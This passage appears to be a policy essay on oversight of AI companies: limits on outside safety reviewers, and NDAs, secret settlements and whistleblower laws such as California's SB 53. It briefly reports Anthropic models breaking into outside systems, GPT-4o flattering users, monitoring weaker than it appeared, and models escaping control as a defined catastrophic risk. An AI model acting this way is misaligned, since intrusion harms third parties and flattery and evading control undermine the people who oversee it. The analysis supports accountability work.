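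Companies can also let reviewers tell the public whether anything important is missing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report opens with a statement that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, apart from redactions noted in the text. Since four competitors accepted this, a company would struggle to argue that such a statement endangers its secrets.

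Redaction does more damage when it removes the evidence for an adverse conclusion. The reviewers may still be able to publish the conclusion, but the company can then reply that they have offered no proof. Readers must decide which organisation to believe, usually with no way to check either account. A reviewer who expects that reply may prefer to write that the evidence was mixed.

Limits on access are probably more dangerous than redaction. METR had read the examples that Anthropic withheld, so it could warn readers that the monitoring was weaker than it looked. Apollo cannot warn readers about records it never sees. The company can then truthfully say that nobody found evidence of a problem, as Meta could when its researchers never collected the data.

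Even so, a restricted review can uncover things the company missed, whether or not the reviewer publishes anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while putting together transcripts for METR, the company came across a set that its search had overlooked, which led it to a fourth case.

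Anthropic compares its embedded reviewers to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners have legal authority. METR and Apollo work at Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement, so a company that dislikes a report can offer worse terms next time or choose another reviewer.

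## What settlement and severance agreements do to whistleblowing

Former employees have often seen more of a company's safety work than any outside reviewer will, and they could describe it without asking the company for access, but many have promised not to. In at least 90% of the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, the whistleblower worked for the organisation that had done wrong, so a company's contracts with its own staff cover nearly everyone likely to report wrongdoing there.

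### Who gains from a secret settlement

Suppose the company in the hypothetical water-plant case dismisses the tester, who sues. The tester has an even chance of winning $400,000 at trial, so the claim is worth $200,000 on average. A trial would cost the tester $60,000 and the company $100,000. The tester is therefore better off settling for anything above $140,000, and the company for anything below $300,000. If they meet halfway, they settle for $220,000, and the tester can still tell people about the fault.

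The company also expects to lose $500,000 in sales if the fault becomes public, as it would after a trial or an open settlement. It would therefore pay up to $800,000 for a settlement that requires the tester to stay silent. The tester would rather be free to speak, but would agree to silence for $50,000.

| | Open settlement | Secret settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Least the tester will accept | $140,000 | $190,000 |
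| Most the company will pay | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| Payment if they meet halfway | $220,000 | $495,000 |
| Value to the tester, after subtracting $50,000 for silence | $220,000 | $445,000 |
| Total cost to the company, including lost sales | $720,000 | $495,000 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | None | $2 million |

Secrecy leaves the tester and the company each $225,000 better off. The last row assumes that publicity would force the company to repair the fault at once. Without publicity, the fault lasts another year, with a 2% chance of an attack that does $100 million of damage to the town around the plant.

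The town could afford to outbid the company for the tester's information, but it doesn't know the information exists. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) gives this as one reason why the company and the employee are unlikely to take full account of other people's losses. The people affected also take no part in the negotiation, and many employees sign before there is anything to hide.

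The result depends on the size of the danger. If the chance of an attack were 0.2%, the expected harm would be $200,000, less than the two sides' combined gain of $450,000. Even then, part of the company's gain from secrecy would come from sales that competitors with safer models would otherwise have made.

Severance agreements can buy silence for much less than settlements can. If, for example, one departing employee in 100 knows something whose disclosure would cost the company $500,000, and nobody knows yet which one, each person's silence is worth an average of $5,000 to the company. Someone with nothing particular to say may well accept that amount, as Neel Nanda's account of leaving Anthropic suggests. A tester who signed on those terms would have received $5,000 for silence that might later have added $275,000 to a settlement.

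Hoffman and Lampmann argue that courts should generally refuse to enforce agreements that conceal sexual wrongdoing, because they harm outsiders. Judges can already reject contracts that violate public policy. Applying this argument to AI companies' agreements is harder because a judge would have to assess a danger that may never have hurt anyone.

### The case for secrecy

If an AI developer could not stop former staff from publishing a model's design, it would have good reason to keep the design from its safety staff. Some confidentiality therefore helps safety staff do their jobs. But *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026) points out that trade secret law already protects most of the valuable information. A company can also protect a design without banning criticism.

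Employees may want privacy too. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) quotes Gloria Allred, a lawyer for harassment victims, who says many clients do not want their families, colleagues or future employers to know what happened. A tester looking for another job might not want employers to know about a lawsuit against the last one. The law can protect this privacy by letting the employee stay anonymous while leaving the facts public.

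The argument that employees get more money by agreeing to secrecy is harder to answer. In the example, silence more than doubles the payment. Debra Katz, another lawyer for harassment victims, has called secrecy an essential condition of many settlements. If companies could not buy secrecy, they might offer less or insist on a trial, and some employees might never come forward.

Engstrom and colleagues tested these predictions on California's STAND Act. Since 2019 the act has barred settlements from hiding the facts of sexual harassment, sexual assault and sex discrimination claims once the employee has filed a lawsuit or a complaint with an agency. A later law extended this to race, religion, age and other characteristics. The researchers analysed more than 250,000 cases filed in Los Angeles before and after the STAND Act took effect, comparing the types of case it covered with others, and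 interviewed about two dozen lawyers.

They found that lawsuit filings fell modestly and slightly more cases lasted over 18 months. Cases had averaged 43.5 docket entries in their first 18 months, and that number fell by an estimated two or so, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

The study had no data on settlement sums, so it relied on the lawyers' opinions. Only one lawyer, who represented employers, thought the law had reduced payments, and only in perhaps 10% of cases. The lawyers for employees all disagreed. These opinions are weaker evidence than the court records, but they come from both sides.

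The law also leaves a large gap, because an employer can still pay for an employee's silence the day before the employee files. Some employers may therefore have started making secret deals earlier. Several lawyers also described settlements that kept secrecy terms the law forbids. Both would help explain why so little changed in court.

Silence may also be worth less in harassment cases than in the example, because the complaint has usually made the main allegations public by the time the two sides settle. In a safety dispute, the company may still have valuable information to keep secret after the complaint is filed. Devin Kim's complaint against xAI, for example, describes his report on Grok but does not publish it.

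### What people disclosed after states limited NDAs

Sockin and colleagues studied laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that took effect in 2019 and 2020 and stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain unlawful conduct at work. They used millions of employer reviews from Glassdoor, where current and former staff can post anonymously. They also used a survey of 33,000 workers to measure how common NDAs were in each industry, from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services.

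They measured how much more reviews changed in industries with many NDAs than in industries with few. They did this in the three states and again in states without such laws, then subtracted one result from the other. This removes the effect of national trends in particular industries. It also removes the effect of other new workplace laws, provided those laws affected all industries in a state equally.

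The final version of the study appeared in 2026. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that average ratings fell by about 6% after the laws changed, mostly among employers that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote roughly 8% more about the disadvantages of their jobs but no more about the advantages, and they became less likely to hide details of their identity.

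Greater candor is a better explanation for the worse reviews than worse workplaces, because the laws gave employers no obvious reason to treat people worse. Reviews still rarely mentioned harassment. In the 2022 draft, about 2% did, so a rise of a quarter adds roughly one mention per 200 reviews.

Reports to regulators are closer to whistleblowing than online reviews are. The 2022 draft found 26% more sexual harassment complaints to the federal agency that handles job discrimination. It also estimated a large rise in workplace inspections prompted by complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* (Cheng, Li and Yang) found a statistically significant rise in inspections that began with a whistleblower. This result is probably the most relevant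 to AI safety, because it concerns employees reporting physical danger to a regulator.

Journalists also seem to hear more when NDAs are weaker. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found more news about companies after states weakened NDAs, particularly about legal problems and social responsibility. The articles were more negative, and share prices reacted more strongly to them, which may mean the agreements had kept important information from investors.

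Disclosure may also lead employers to fix problems. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, compared sites of the same company in states with and without new limits on NDAs. In states with the limits, workplace safety and other conditions improved and companies filled vacancies faster. However, *Protected but Punished* (Cho, Rhee and Kretschmer, 2025) found that companies with a history of misconduct may cut wages when the law protects whistleblowers better, an effect it links largely to secrecy terms.

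The American studies of NDA limits provide less evidence than the same number of independent studies would, because they examine overlapping groups of states that changed their laws at about the same time. Those changes came soon after #MeToo had encouraged people to speak about harassment, and shortly before or during the pandemic. When Sockin and colleagues accounted for news coverage of NDAs, their estimate of the laws' effect on ratings shrank by a fifth, which may mean that some people spoke up because they had learned from the news that they could.

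### How far this applies to AI safety staff

No comparable study of AI safety staff seems to exist. People in both settings stay silent mainly because they fear what their employer might do, but AI safety staff often have more to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo risked vested equity worth nearly $2 million at OpenAI, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

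Anonymity also protects AI safety staff less, because perhaps five people know the result of a particular model test, while thousands could have written a Glassdoor review of a large retailer.

Harassment victims and AI testers differ most in what they would disclose. A victim can describe what happened without revealing how a product works, but a tester's best evidence may be a transcript, a description of a safeguard or an unpublished score, and the state laws in these studies still let employers protect trade secrets. Looser agreements would therefore probably lead to more criticism from AI staff but not necessarily more evidence, which fits the public departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

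The open letter asking for a right to warn appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement clauses. The timing is weak evidence that the release led to the letter, because the scandal that made OpenAI release people also encouraged them to speak, and Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had never signed the clause. The studies give good reason to expect more disclosure when agreements loosen, but not to apply a figure such as 24% to an AI company.

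### What an agreement cannot forbid

SEC Rule 21F-17 bans any action that impedes someone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC, the US financial regulator. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule. The SEC first used the rule against an NDA in the 2015 KBR case, which ended in a $130,000 penalty, according to the National Whistleblower Center.

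Later penalties were larger. In 2023 the SEC fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million for making some departing employees declare that they had filed no complaints with regulators before it would pay them deferred compensation (covered by Ogletree Deakins). The same year, Monolith Resources, a privately owned energy company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that made people give up whistleblower rewards. This case matters for AI start-ups because it shows that the rule also applies to companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange. In September 2024 seven companies together paid more than $3 million over similar terms.

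The rule covers AI safety concerns only when they also fall under securities law. If Figure AI misled investors about its safety plan, as Robert Gruendel alleges, an employee could report that to the SEC whatever their contract said. The rule would not help an employee worried about a dangerous model that the company had described honestly to its investors.

A 2016 federal law also lets a person reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. OSHA reviews settlements in whistleblower cases and refuses to approve terms that discourage further reports, according to The National Law Review's *OSHA to Employers No Gagging Whistleblowers*. O'Melveny's *DOJ and OSHA Target NDAs that Undermine Whistleblower Protection Laws* (2025) describes a warning that prosecutors deciding on charges could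 count it against a company if its NDAs may deter reports of antitrust crimes.

Since 2022, California has barred severance agreements from stopping departing employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including conduct they reasonably believe to be unlawful. An employer that offers severance must tell the employee about the right to consult a lawyer and allow at least five business days to do so. The employer can still keep the severance amount secret.

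California law protects a former tester who says a company broke safety law, but not necessarily one who says it was reckless. OpenAI's old ban on criticism covered both statements, so the law would have removed only part of the ban.

At least 16 US states restrict secret settlements in some way, according to Stanford Law School's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026). New York allows secrecy if the person complaining prefers it. The brief calls such laws "phantom reforms" because an employer can pressure people into saying they prefer secrecy.

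The remaining general protection comes from the federal National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), it ruled that an employer breaks the law by offering employees a severance agreement whose broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms make them give up their labour rights, even if they never sign it and face no threat. Thompson Coburn (2026) explains that the ruling protects non-supervisory staff, including those without a union.

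The National Labor Relations Board's McLaren Macomb decision was still in force in early December 2026, as far as public reports show, but the board may overturn it. In April the board applied the decision again because it lacked the three-member majority it traditionally requires to overturn a precedent, according to Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now*. Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb* (2026) reports that an administrative law judge also relied on it in May. But the board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, has asked the board to overrule the decision in a case called Valley Radiology, according to The National Law Review's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb and Other Biden-Era Labor Precedent*. The board now has a Republican majority, and she is likely to succeed, according to Mondaq's *Relief May Soon Be On The Way For Employers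 Before The NLRB*.

Reversing the ruling would affect AI safety staff less than many other workers. Labour law protects people who act together over pay and working conditions. A tester who warned that a model could help strangers attack a water plant would fit that description poorly, unlike staff who complained that Figure's robots might hit them. Heads of safety teams may also count as supervisors, whom the ruling mostly excludes.

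### Dangers that break no law

Most of these rules protect reports of illegal conduct, but a company can take serious risks with AI without breaking the law. In 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gave the example of a developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which might not break any existing law. California's Senate Bill 53 fills part of this gap by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so the report's example could now be illegal.

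| Law | Whom it protects | Can the danger be lawful? | Who may receive the report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if it is catastrophic | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues able to investigate or correct it | In force |
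| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Yes, if it is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody separately | Not applicable | Not applicable | Signed; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors and others | Generally no | Employers and authorities, or the public in limited cases | Applies to AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 |
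| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, and contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly to a specific danger | Federal officials, Congress and managers | Bill not passed |

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold only the largest models reach. These developers may not use a contract to prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, or retaliate against an employee who makes one. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

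A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The water-plant tester would probably not qualify on this ground, even if the attack could kill hundreds of people. A human attacker requests and uses the commands the model writes, so the model is not acting without human oversight. The tester might still be protected if the launch broke the company's published framework. Kim's concern about racial bias in Grok and the flattery that OpenAI's testers partly noticed in GPT-4o would both fall outside the definition of catastrophe.

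SB 53 also protects reports to only a narrow set of recipients. A covered employee can go to the attorney general, but the law does not protect disclosures to a journalist or to METR. It does not mention contractors or former employees either, though departing employees are the ones who sign severance agreements.

SB 53 lets an employee who suffers retaliation sue, ask for an emergency court order and recover legal fees after winning, but it offers no financial rewards like those the SEC pays. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. Sharing reports with directors addresses the problem of executives who keep warnings from the board, but only for reports made through the channel. A worried employee may just email an executive instead, as two at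 OpenAI reportedly did.

New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who report dangers that break no law, and it does so with fewer conditions. It has no threshold of 50 casualties and is not limited to safety staff, so it would probably protect the water-plant tester if they worked in New York. The RAISE Act, the state's new law on advanced AI, has no separate whistleblower protection, but the general law makes this gap less serious than it looks. However, many of the employees in these disputes worked in California.

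The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Ignoring a serious danger may therefore be a breach in the EU, though it would be lawful in much of the United States. Contracts cannot waive the directive's protections, and the directive allows public disclosure in some cases, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive may offer little protection to an engineer employed in the United States, even if the model is sold in the EU.

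The federal bill would extend protection across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a senator or representative will have to reintroduce it.

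Another proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would protect whistleblowers but block state rules on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. If the final wording blocked SB 53's employee protections and the federal ones were weaker, employees in California would have less protection than they do now. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may act sooner than Congress.

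Even with a broad legal right to report danger, employees would still have to prove why they lost their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues cite the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed after she objected to ChatGPT's "adult mode". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies.

### How a void clause still silences people

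An unenforceable contract term can still keep people from speaking out, because those who signed it may not know that it is void. The 2022 draft by Sockin and colleagues describes a woman who spoke on a podcast about the racism she had experienced at a large technology company, then remembered her NDA and asked the host to take the episode down. She did so without being sued, and a court might well have refused to enforce the agreement.

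People who know their legal rights can still lose money by exercising them. Suppose the tester who accepted $495,000 learns that there is only a 10% chance a court would uphold the silence clause. If the tester speaks, there is a 50% chance that the company will sue. Defending the case would cost $100,000, and if the tester lost, they would also have to repay the settlement.

| The tester's situation | Expected cost of speaking |
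|---|---|
| Wrongly believes the clause is certain to hold | About $300,000 |
| Knows the clause is probably void, but must pay for a lawyer | About $75,000 |
| Knows this, and can recover the lawyer's fees after winning | About $30,000 |

Freedom to speak was worth $50,000 to this tester, so only someone in the last position would use it. Even then, a cautious person might keep quiet for fear of a small chance of losing almost $600,000. The town near the water plant would gain far more than $50,000 from the warning, but it would not help pay the tester's legal bill.

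deHaan and colleagues cite a survey in which employees said they obeyed aggressive NDAs because they feared lawsuits, losing their severance, damage to their reputation and trouble finding another job. If a court later refused to enforce the clause, that would remove only some of these harms. If the agreement requires arbitration, the employer may also get an order silencing the employee, as Meta did against Sarah Wynn-Williams, long before anyone decides whether the clause is valid.

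Employers lose little by including a void clause if the worst outcome is that a court ignores it. One lawyer for employees told Engstrom and colleagues that a client could "just sign the thing", since it would be void anyway. That advice is reasonable for a client who can call a lawyer, but a former employee who reads the agreement alone three years later sees only a promise to stay silent.

Penalties for offering an illegal clause, such as those under the SEC's rule and *McLaren Macomb*, deal with this better than only declaring the clause void, because the employer can be punished even if nobody dares to break it. Letting employees recover legal fees also helps. The Stanford brief reports that the strongest state laws on secret settlements allow this when an employer tries to enforce a forbidden term, but those laws mainly cover harassment and discrimination.

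SB 53 requires developers to give covered employees clear notice of their whistleblowing rights. A company that has used broad clauses in the past could also write to everyone who signed them, stating which promises it will not enforce and which reports they may make. The letter would be most useful if it named the regulators and gave examples, because a general exception for "rights protected by law" leaves readers to find out what those rights are.
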